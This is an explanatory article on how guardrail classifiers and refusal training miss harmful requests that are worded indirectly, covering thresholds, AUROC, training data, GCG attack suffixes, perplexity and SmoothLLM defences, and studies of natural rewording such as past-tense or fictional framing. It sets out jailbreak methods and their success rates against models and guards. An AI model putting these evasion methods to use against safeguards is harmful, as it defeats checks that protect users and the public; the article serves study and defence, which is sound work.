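# How Guardrail Classifiers Miss Harmful Requests That Look Harmless

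## How a guardrail classifier decides, and what lies outside its training data

A guardrail classifier, or guard, is a model that reads a query sent to an AI system, and sometimes the system's reply, and flags what the system should not answer. The language model that serves users is called the protected model. Developers also train the protected model to refuse harmful requests, but refusal is not reliable, as Karne (2026) notes in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, so companies add guards as a separate check. Guards catch bluntly worded harmful requests well. They do much worse when the same requests use indirect language, an unfamiliar setting, or a field that their training examples barely covered, even when nobody is trying to fool them. This is mostly because of how a guard turns text into a verdict, where its operators set the cut-off, and which examples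 it learned from.

### One query's path through a deployed system

Suppose a patient pastes in a blood test and asks what a raised liver enzyme means. A guard scores the text, and the system compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the query passes to the protected model, which answers or refuses. If the score is above it, the guard flags the query, and the operator decides how flagged queries are handled. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers on the Claude Fable models check every request, including the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads with it. A flag usually moves the conversation to a less capable model, but some flagged requests get no answer.

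At Fable 5's launch, the classifier would probably have flagged the blood-test question, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then rewrote the rules behind the classifier, generated new training data from them and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85%. The company expects the retrained classifier to allow everyday uses such as reading lab results, so the same question would probably no longer be flagged.

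A second guard may read the reply. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a guard on the input avoids running the main model on requests it blocks, while a guard on the output can catch an innocent-looking request that draws a harmful answer. Conversely, unsafe prompts often ended in safe replies in *TRACE*, a benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) that labels prompts, reasoning and replies separately, so a correct verdict on the prompt does not establish whether the reply is safe.

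Some replies can only be understood alongside the question, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's separate input guard with one that scores the query, then re-scores the growing reply alongside the query after each batch of tokens (word fragments). This took about 50% more computation, which the team offset with a cascade. A guard that needs little computation screens all traffic, and one that needs more checks only what the first marks as suspicious, roughly a tenth of traffic in one version. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

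### The kinds of guard and where their scores come from

The commonest guard is a fine-tuned text classifier: a language model that developers train further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built at Meta from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, followed by the category of harm if there is one. The score comes from the probabilities behind that first word. In the notation of Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, slightly simplified,

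$$s(x)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

where *x* is the query and each *z* is the raw number the model assigns to that word as its next output. The result lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability of harm, though it is a poor one. Liu and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy for nine guards on twelve datasets. Even WildGuard, the best of them on prompts, showed an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and several guards put most of their verdicts above 90% confidence. A score of 0.1 therefore does not mean one chance in ten of harm.

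Another kind reads a written policy each time it runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the one applies to the other, and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the traditional classifier, which never sees the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. Developers can revise a policy without retraining anything. But the company also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and that reasoning over every item is slow and expensive, so internally it lets small, fast classifiers choose what the reasoning model will look at. (The border between the two kinds is a little blurred. Llama Guard also has a list of harm categories in its input, but it learned to apply them from labelled examples.)

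An activation probe does not read the text at all. It is a small classifier on the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while processing a query. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write its decision as

$$\text{flag}(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \sigma\big(f(X)+b\big)>\tau$$

Here *X* holds the activations for each token, *f* is the trained probe, *b* is a constant, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. Since the protected model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. The Google DeepMind team estimates that it needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model guard. The team also combined the two methods, using two thresholds. Queries below the lower threshold pass, queries above the upper one are flagged, and only those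 in between go to a language model. With about 8% of queries sent to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars are wide.

### Threshold, recall and AUROC

At a given threshold, a guard's recall is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

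Operators usually start from the false-positive rate, because almost everything they receive is harmless and each false flag annoys a legitimate user. They collect *n* harmless queries *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, score them all, choose a tolerable rate α, and set

$$\tau_\alpha=\min\Big\{t:\ \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i: s(b_i)>t\}\le\alpha\Big\}$$

In words, τ is the lowest cut-off that no more than a share α of the harmless pool exceeds. Karne used 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with α = 1%, so each guard could flag at most 100 of them. Cunningham and colleagues set the guard's cut-off on the same collection with a stricter α of 0.1%. The formula limits false alarms on one particular pool, but it doesn't take harmful requests into account, so it doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

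Researchers often report a number that needs no threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless query, with ties counting half. A coin-flipping guard gets 0.5 and a perfect one 1.0. A high AUROC can sit beside a low recall, as some invented numbers make plain. Take 1,000 harmless queries and 100 harmful ones:

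| Score | Harmless queries | Harmful requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 940 | 0 |

The 30 top-scoring harmful requests each score higher than all 1,000 harmless queries, and the other 70 each score higher than 940. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 30,000 + 65,800 = 95,800 of the 100,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.958. If the operator allows a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.60. Ten harmless queries exceed it, but so do only 30 of the 100 harmful requests, so recall is 30%. To catch the other 70, the operator would have to lower the threshold below 0.40 and accept 60 false flags per thousand harmless queries, six times the allowed rate. The guard ranks these 70 above nearly all harmless queries but still misses them, because a small group of harmless queries that look alarming pushes the threshold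 above their scores.

Real guards behave this way. On a set of indirectly worded harmful requests, Karne measured an AUROC of 0.96 for WildGuard, which flagged 54% of the requests at the 1% setting. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.85 and flagged 40%.

Where the line for flagging content is drawn matters about as much as the choice of guard. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and lets the operator decide whether controversial items count as flagged. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that the four-billion-parameter version had a recall of 84%, the best of 14 guards, when controversial items counted as flagged. When they counted as safe, recall fell to 47%, which would have placed the model tenth, while precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 69% to 89%.

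### What the guard learned from, and what it meets

The examples behind a guard come from somewhere, with their own mix of topics, styles and frequencies. That range is the training distribution. The published sets differ enormously in size:

| Guard | Published training data | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 13,997 prompts with responses, a quarter of them held back for evaluation | Prompts from an Anthropic dataset, responses from a Llama model, labels from Meta's red team |
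| WildGuard (2024) | 86,759 items | Mostly synthetic, with some annotator-written prompts and 1,888 from real user traffic |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | More than 1.19 million samples | Human-annotated and synthetic, partly machine-translated |

The WildGuard figures come from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), and the Qwen3Guard figures come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). The figure of 13,997 applies only to the original Llama Guard, because later versions are different models.

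Totals like these say little about any one corner of the data. Of Llama Guard's 13,997 prompts, 3,915 concern criminal planning, 166 guns and illegal weapons, and 89 suicide and self-harm. With a quarter held back, some 67 self-harm prompts were left to learn from. Training adjusts the guard to reduce its average error over all examples,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(s(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where *y* is the label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong score. A type of query that makes up 0.6% of the examples carries 0.6% of the weight in that average, and a type that is missing carries none. Whatever the guard does with a missing type is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. That by-product is sometimes quite good, since guards inherit a broad knowledge of language from the models underneath them. But nothing in training checks it.

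Deployment traffic, the queries a system receives once it is live, never exactly matches the training distribution. People write in other languages, paste in long documents, carry on conversations over many turns and ask about things that became important last month. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues at Google found that probes trained on short inputs generalised badly to long ones, even though the subject, cyberattacks, was the same.

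Llama Guard's results give a rough measure of the effect. On held-out prompts from its own dataset, it scored 0.945 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to how rare the harmful items are. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts it had not trained on, it scored 0.626, still ahead of the other tools that Inan and colleagues tested. Not all of that drop is failure to generalise, because ToxicChat's labels follow a different policy and its toxic prompts are rarer, which by itself lowers the score. Only about 7% of its test prompts are toxic, against nearly half in Llama Guard's own data.

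The obvious remedy is to train on real traffic, which OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) called necessary for good performance in production. OpenAI scored random samples of production data with the current guard, then sent human labellers some items picked at random and some picked for their high scores. Picking high-scoring items makes labelling efficient, but it selects only content the guard already scores as likely harmful. A harmful query with a very low score reaches labellers mainly through the random picks, few of which are harmful.

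### Indirect, unfamiliar, or merely odd

A benign-looking query is fluent, seems ordinary, and has no overt sign of harm. The term covers both harmful and harmless requests. Writers cause confusion when they treat every surprising input to a guard as the same problem.

One case is a harmful request phrased indirectly. The training data may contain thousands of examples on the same subject, but the request only implies its aim. Karne uses "explicitness" to mean how directly a query states its aim, independent of what it asks for. To isolate the effect of explicitness, Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, then had language models and human annotators check that the intent had stayed the same. Any difference in a guard's verdict across the three versions is therefore due to wording.

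A guard can also miss a harmful request because it comes from an unfamiliar field or uses an unfamiliar frame. Such a request is an out-of-distribution query, meaning one of a kind that is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Someone may state a harmful aim plainly, but in the vocabulary of a speciality that no annotator thought to include, so the guard has learned nothing that links that vocabulary to harm. Inan and colleagues acknowledged in their limitations section that Llama Guard may judge wrongly where a verdict needs knowledge beyond its training data, and they did not claim that their examples covered their policy perfectly.

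Some harmless queries are merely unusual, such as questions about the chemistry of medieval ink or the parasites of an obscure fish. The risk is that the classifier will wrongly flag them. Harmless queries that resemble harmful ones pose a similar problem. WildGuard's developers deliberately trained on several thousand of these, some using alarming words innocently and others covering sensitive subjects that are safe to discuss. Anthropic took the opposite approach with Fable 5's biology classifier, keeping a safety margin of queries that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign.

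| Query | Harmful? | What is rare about it | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect request on a familiar subject | Yes | The wording, sometimes | Miss |
| Request from an unfamiliar field or frame | Yes | The subject or the setting | Miss |
| Unusual but innocent query | No | The subject or the setting | False flag |

The first row includes "sometimes" because indirect phrasing is common in ordinary speech, and a polite, vague request about a familiar topic may lie close to many training examples, most of them harmless. The classifier can therefore miss a harmful request that isn't obviously out of distribution. An unfamiliarity detector, which scores how far an input lies from the training data, may give such a request a low score. Its score also doesn't indicate whether an unfamiliar request is harmful.

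All of this assumes that the harm is in one query, but it can also be spread over several that are each harmless alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates direct harm, where a single message shows the harmful intent, from contextual harm, where only a set of messages together does. In contextual harm, the correct label for each message is "harmless", so a guard that judged each query perfectly on its own would pass them all. Better training data cannot fix this, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues instead for monitors that track queries across separate conversations.

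## How natural rewording differs from optimised attack strings

The best-studied attacks on guards use optimised strings, text that no person would write. An automatic search changes the text step by step until a model or a guard fails. In natural rewording, a person, or a language model asked to rephrase the request, words it another way without such a search, perhaps by moving it into the past tense. People often call both "jailbreaks", a loose name for any input that gets a harmful answer out of a model that should refuse. However, several defences that stop nearly all optimised strings have little effect on natural rewording. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between malicious distribution shift, where someone deliberately modifies a harmful prompt, and natural distribution shift, where harmless-seeming prompts are only related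 in meaning to harmful ones.

### What the search looks for

The standard case is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced. The user's harmful request stays exactly as it was, and the search works only on a suffix, a block of extra text after the request. Its objective is to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing:

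$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S}\;-\log p(T\mid G,S)$$

Here *G* is the request, *S* the suffix, *T* an agreeable opening, and *p* the probability that the model assigns to that opening. At each step, the search uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would help most and shortlists them. It then tests a batch from the shortlist and keeps the best.

Finding an optimised attack string takes a lot of computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) allowed the search 513,000 model evaluations across two models to find suffixes of 20 tokens. They estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. The attacker also needs a model's weights to compute gradients, although strings found on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

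This objective does not reward coherent text, so the result is usually a plainly worded harmful request followed by gibberish. Both parts make the attack easier to detect.

### Why simple defences catch the strings

A perplexity filter picks up the gibberish. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, token by token:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

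Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, regardless of whether it is harmful. Fluent text scores low and random tokens score high. Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on five models, setting its threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard collection of bluntly worded harmful requests. At most 1% of the GCG prompts got through. The filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it scored short windows of text separately, which is too many for most deployed systems. Every plain AdvBench request passed, because the team had chosen the threshold that way.

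The perplexity filter is nearly useless against fluent text. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) tested 15 defences on two sets of prompts. The perplexity filter caught 9.1% of the harmful prompts in the set that included GCG strings. The other set had 376 harmful prompts, mostly in natural language, and the filter caught one of them (0.3%). Its overall accuracy on that set implies that it also flagged about one in seven of the harmless prompts.

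Optimised strings are fragile as well as odd. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate below 1%. Their defence makes *N* copies of a prompt, randomly alters each one, runs them all through the model and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. If each altered copy independently has a probability α of drawing a harmless reply, the defence succeeds with probability

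$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

The vote amplifies the more likely result for a single copy. If each of nine copies has an 80% chance of stopping the attack (α = 0.8), the vote stops 98% of attempts. But a fluent question usually keeps its meaning after a few typos, so a model that would answer the original will probably answer most of the copies too. At α = 0.2, the same vote stops only 2% of attempts.

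Some classifiers can also use the plain request that the suffix is attached to. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a small guard that turns each query into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and scores that list. The embedding averages over all the tokens, and according to the team, the harmful request dominates this average while the suffix adds mostly noise. The guard flagged all 60 GCG-style prompts, with a mean score of 0.79 against a threshold of 0.25. It flagged none of 60 harmful requests framed as something harmless, such as research or teaching, and their mean score was 0.05. Those 60 requests came from a known attack method, so they aren't strictly natural rewordings, but they are fluent and their framing hides the aim.

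Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 framed requests without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the precision of 95.2% and recall of 95.9% they report for the guard at 0.25, which imply roughly 120 false flags on the same harmless prompts. A threshold of 0.03 would flag those prompts too. The contrast between 60 out of 60 and none out of 60 is still striking, though the samples are small and the team does not say that it optimised the GCG-style strings against any model. All the harmless prompts, in both training and testing, also came from one collection. The guard may partly have learned to recognise that collection, and only a test that leaves out whole datasets would show whether it did.

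Optimised strings often look odd, but they don't have to, and newer search methods also optimise for fluency. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared five families of attack on six models with harmless prompts that had a similar spread of perplexity. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity detected attacks no better than chance, while scoring short windows gave an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91.

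Their own detector tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and raises an alarm when the uncertainty stays unusually high. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. The method relies on the observation that ordinarily worded requests, whether harmless or malicious, show much the same uncertainty as the operator's standing instructions to the model, whereas an optimised suffix often shifts it. A naturally reworded request has no suffix to cause that shift, so this detector would presumably miss it.

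Guardrail classifiers do fairly well on suffix attacks, probably because the prompt still states the harmful request openly. In a test by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, the original Llama Guard caught 85% of 724 such prompts and its successor caught 67%, even though the attackers had also optimised some of the prompts to lower Llama Guard's harm score.

### Natural prompts close to a known request

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether models refuse natural prompts that contain no optimised string. They did not measure guards directly, but their explanation treats a safety-trained model as a classifier in front of an unrestricted model, which is close to how a guard works.

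The team pictures text as a set of regions, mostly nested inside one another:

| Region | What it contains | What an attacker or user might send from it |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Prompts used in safety training | A known harmful request, which the model refuses |
| R1 | Text close to those prompts | A near copy of a known request |
| R2 | The pre-training data, standing in for natural text | A natural question on the same subject |
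| R3 | All text that has a meaning | A fluent prompt crafted to get past a safeguard |
| R4 | All possible text | A request with a GCG suffix |

Safety training covers R0, and developers hope its effect extends beyond it. Failures in the outer parts of R4 are unsurprising, because the space of possible strings is so large that any model will almost certainly fail on some of them. Failures within R2 are more worrying, because R2 contains people's ordinary questions.

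To say which natural prompts count as related to a seed request *x*, Addepalli and colleagues define the set

$$\mathcal{T}_{x,\varepsilon}=\{x' : x'\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{nat}}\ \text{ and }\ 1-\cos(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\mathrm{Enc}(x'))<\varepsilon\}$$

A prompt *x′* belongs to the set if it is natural text and its embedding, Enc(*x′*), points in nearly the same direction as the seed's, with ε setting how close the two must be. The weak part of this definition is $\mathcal{D}_{\text{nat}}$, because no one can list all natural text, so the team offers indirect evidence that its questions belong there. A language model scored the least likely five-word stretch of each prompt, and the average log-likelihood of that stretch was −48 for the seed requests, −55 for the team's questions and −145 for GCG prompts. The questions were also short, averaging 101 characters against 86 for the seeds and 193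 for GCG.

The team took 100 seed requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of misuse in ten categories. Language models wrote about 1,000 related questions for each seed. The team neither told these models to get past a safeguard nor used the target model's replies to improve the questions. As a baseline, the team also collected about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each seed. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the replies were harmful.

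GPT-4o refused all 100 seed requests, but it gave a harmful answer to at least one related question for 89 of them and to at least one paraphrase for 67. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase keeps most of the features that safety training has linked to harm, while a related question ranges more widely and brings in features that the training never covered. They present this as an intuition and did not test it separately.

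### How the attacks fare under defences

The team then tested GPT-3.5 with several defences in place. The figures are attack success rates, the share of seed requests for which at least one attempt produced a harmful answer. PAIR is an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's replies.

| Attack | No defence | Non-dictionary words removed | Synonyms substituted | SmoothLLM |
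|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |
| PAIR | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| Natural questions | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

SmoothLLM eliminated GCG's successes but lowered the success rate of natural questions by only 13 points, from 95% to 82%. That fits the account of fragility above, but the comparison probably overstates the gap. Each seed seems to have been tested with many natural questions, any one of which could count as a success, but with only one GCG string. In the team's main test on GPT-3.5, a seed had on average 123 successful questions out of 1,000. If a defence stopped 98% of successful questions, each independently of the others, a seed with 123 of them would still have at least one left 92% of the time. The 13-point drop is therefore compatible with a defence that blocks most individual questions. A fairer test would compare the share of single prompts that each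 defence stops.

### From 1,000 tries to a rate per query

The same problem affects the headline result for GPT-4o. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of rewordings of seed *i* that draw a harmful answer, and let there be *m* seeds. The expected attack success rate after *n* tries at each seed is roughly

$$A_n=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^n\Big]$$

and with a single try it reduces to the average of the *p*ᵢ, which is the rate per query. For GPT-4o and the natural questions, the measured success rate over 1,000 tries was 89%. The average number of successes was 36.22 per 1,000, so the rate per query was 3.6%. Paraphrases had a success rate of 67% over 1,000 tries and 22.47 successes per 1,000, or 2.2% per query.

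The rate per query is the relevant measure for ordinary traffic, because most people ask once and don't try 1,000 wordings to find one that works. If 10,000 users each sent one harmful question of this natural kind, the expected number of harmful answers would be about 360, compared with about 225 if they sent paraphrases. Real traffic has its own mix of subjects and wordings, so these numbers are not a forecast. The 89% figure applies to an attacker who can try 1,000 questions and keep whichever succeeds.

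The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking:

| Model | Seeds with a success in 1,000 tries: natural questions | Same, paraphrases | Successes per 1,000 queries: natural questions | Same, paraphrases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 67% | 36 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 68% | 45 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 53% | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 92% | 123 | 264 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 96% | 88% | 71 | 182 |
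| Mistral 7B | 97% | 91% | 95 | 357 |

On the last three models, natural questions break more seed requests, but paraphrases succeed two to four times as often per query. Addepalli and colleagues think the seed requests were probably in the safety training of the top three models but not of the others. If a model hasn't learned to refuse a request, almost any light rewording of it will work, so there is less advantage in asking a question that differs more from the seed.

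Success rates also varied widely between seeds. On GPT-4o, 11 of the 100 seeds produced no successes in 1,000 tries each, while 8 produced at least 100. If every seed had the average 3.6% chance per question, practically all of them would have produced at least one. A user's chance of getting a harmful answer therefore depends heavily on what the request is about.

The absolute rates are uncertain, too. On 300 human-labelled answers, the GPT-4o-mini judge wrongly classified 10.5% of the safe ones as unsafe, which is more than the 3.6% that the team measured with it. Those answers were probably harder to judge than a flat refusal, so the error in the main experiment was likely smaller, but some unknown part of the 3.6% will be harmless answers. A chart in the same paper also shows about 3.3 successes per 100 queries for GPT-3.5, while the table implies 12.3. The gap between natural questions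 and paraphrases is somewhat more reliable, since the same judge scored both.

### A difference of degree

Requests differ in how much searching went into their wording. A person who asks one question, once, with no thought of the safeguard does no searching. Trying 1,000 questions and counting any success is a weak search, because it selects the best of many attempts but uses no gradients or feedback from failures. PAIR searches more by using the target's replies, though it still writes fluent text. GCG searches much more extensively, with hundreds of thousands of evaluations and feedback at every step.

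The ends of the scale still differ enough to matter for defence:

| | Optimised attack string | Natural rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the text | An attacker running an automatic search | Any user, or a language model asked to rephrase |
| Access needed | Usually the weights of the target or of a similar model | Ordinary use of the system |
| How it looks | Often a plain request plus gibberish, though newer strings are fluent | Short and fluent, with the request itself changed |
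| Which defence works | Perplexity filters and random perturbation on odd, fragile strings; classifiers that respond to the plain request | Filters for odd text do little; training on more varied wording is the likelier remedy |
| What a failure shows | Some input exists that defeats the safeguard | The safeguard does not carry over to wording that people might use anyway |

The last row affects how to read a test result. A successful GCG string shows that a weakness exists, which matters a great deal if the concern is determined attackers, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into that weakness. A natural rewording that succeeds on its first try is evidence about everyday use, while one that is the best of 1,000 is closer to evidence about attackers. A guard can therefore pass a demanding test against optimised strings and still miss a substantial share of politely worded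 harmful requests.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 1,000-question test on models from 2025 or 2026, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimised strings succeeded 4.0% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 62.6% of the time on a model with half a billion parameters. These attacks used a small search budget.

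OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares GPT-5 with the company's earlier model o3 on safety-related prompts sampled from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad ends, and by 10 points on malicious ones. A rate per query matters for this kind of traffic. But the malicious group includes prompts that state harmful intent as well as prompts that strongly imply it, so the gain there may come mostly from bluntly worded requests.

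The closest recent evidence for guards is Karne's test, which used no optimised strings. WildGuard still missed nearly half of the indirectly worded requests.

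## How indirect wording lowers a guard's score

Rewording a request usually changes several things at once, including its length, vocabulary, how explicitly it states its aim and sometimes what it asks for. Karne tried to vary only explicitness across indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. All four text guards tested flagged the indirect versions less often than the blunt ones, and for three of them the difference was at least 45 percentage points.

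### One request at three levels

The requests came from three public benchmarks: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. The language model Claude Opus 5 rated how explicit each original was on a scale from 1 to 10, kept it word for word as the indirect, direct or blunt version, and wrote the other two. An indirect version only implies the aim, often through a euphemism, a hypothetical or a fictional frame. A direct version names the action in neutral words. A blunt version states the aim outright in charged language, and may add that the act is illegal or say whom it would hurt.

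To take a harmless example, someone who wants to skip a dinner could ask indirectly how a character in a story might miss one without offending anyone. They could also ask directly how to get out of a dinner, or bluntly demand a convincing lie to tell the host.

Two language-model judges then checked every set. Karne accepted a set only if both judges agreed that the intent was preserved and if their average explicitness score rose by at least two points at each level. This took more than one attempt for 242 of the 647 requests. The final average scores were 3.3 for indirect versions, 6.2 for direct ones and 9.1 for blunt ones.

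Two human annotators checked 100 sampled sets in shuffled order. They judged the intent to be the same across versions in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They had more trouble ranking the direct and blunt versions, and reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore better supported than the one between direct and blunt wording.

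Length doesn't explain the results on its own. The median length is 20 tokens for the direct version, 32 for the blunt one and 46 for the indirect one. Blunt and indirect wording both add words to the direct version, but blunt wording raises the flag rate and indirect wording lowers it.

The choice of requests limits what the experiment covers. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to handle, mostly about biology. Only 14 of the remaining 647 were already indirect, so one language model wrote nearly all the indirect versions, which may share a style that real users don't have.

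### What the guards flagged

Each guard kept the same 1% threshold, set on the WildChat prompts, at every level.

| Guard | Flagged: indirect | Flagged: direct | Flagged: blunt | AUROC: indirect | AUROC: direct | AUROC: blunt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
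| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Most of the drop happens between the direct and indirect versions. Llama Guard 3 loses 62 points between those two, compared with 17 between the blunt and direct versions. Comparing direct with indirect wording is also fairer, because a blunt version may include a criminal purpose, which a guard ought to use as evidence, while a direct version only names the action.

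WildGuard's flag rate is 34 points lower for indirect requests than for direct ones, but its AUROC is only 0.03 lower, so it still ranks indirect requests well against harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 ranks them less well, with an AUROC of 0.70. A harmless prompt outscores an indirect harmful request in about three pairs out of ten, so no threshold would separate the two groups well.

Indirect wording affects gpt-oss-safeguard the least, but its figures are also the least reliable. Its scores cluster so close to 1 that the threshold is within a hundred-millionth of 1, where numerical noise affects some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed between runs, so Karne took the majority of three runs. The clustering may also partly explain why it flags only 76% of the blunt requests.

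In later experiments, Karne tested Qwen3Guard at a range of thresholds on 105 indirect requests, all of which the protected model had answered. The guard caught 24% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, 45% at 2% and 68% at 10%. Many of the requests missed at the 1% rate therefore scored close to the threshold, but about a third of all the requests would get through even if the operator accepted a 10% rate.

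The flag rates also depend on which harmless queries set the threshold. On a second collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts. An operator with similar traffic would need higher thresholds to keep flagging only 1% of harmless prompts, and would catch fewer indirect requests.

The source of the harmful requests matters even more. Karne's breakdown by benchmark implies that WildGuard flagged about 33% of the indirect requests from Aegis 2.0 and 65% of those from HarmBench, while Qwen3Guard flagged about 21% and 51%. Both guards flagged 99% of the blunt versions overall, so they must have caught nearly all of the blunt Aegis requests. Their low flag rates on the indirect Aegis requests therefore come from the rewording, which lowers the guards' flag rates far more on some sets of requests than on others.

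### Similar drops in other tests

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 also did worse on reworded requests. Its AUROC was 1.000 on 600 prompts from familiar sources and 0.811 on 2,248 reworded ones. The harmful rewordings included slang, technical terms, persuasive arguments and known jailbreak tactics.

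Mishra and colleagues also made harmless prompts look suspicious, either by changing a word or two or by wrapping them in the same jailbreak tactics. The drop therefore comes both from harmful requests that score too low and from harmless ones that score too high, so softer wording explains only part of it. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.75 on the same prompts.

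*GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard, describes individual cases of this pattern in its error analysis. The guard's misses include requests that imply harm without explicit harm words and requests for persuasive misinformation phrased as ordinary writing tasks.

An older result suggests that a commercial filter had the same weakness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 requests from JailbreakBench into questions about how people did something in the past. They were mainly testing whether models would still refuse:

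| Model | Original request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The figures are attack success rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a stricter Llama 3 judge, GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 65%. Twenty attempts is a weak search, but even a single past-tense question succeeded for 57% of the requests on GPT-4o.

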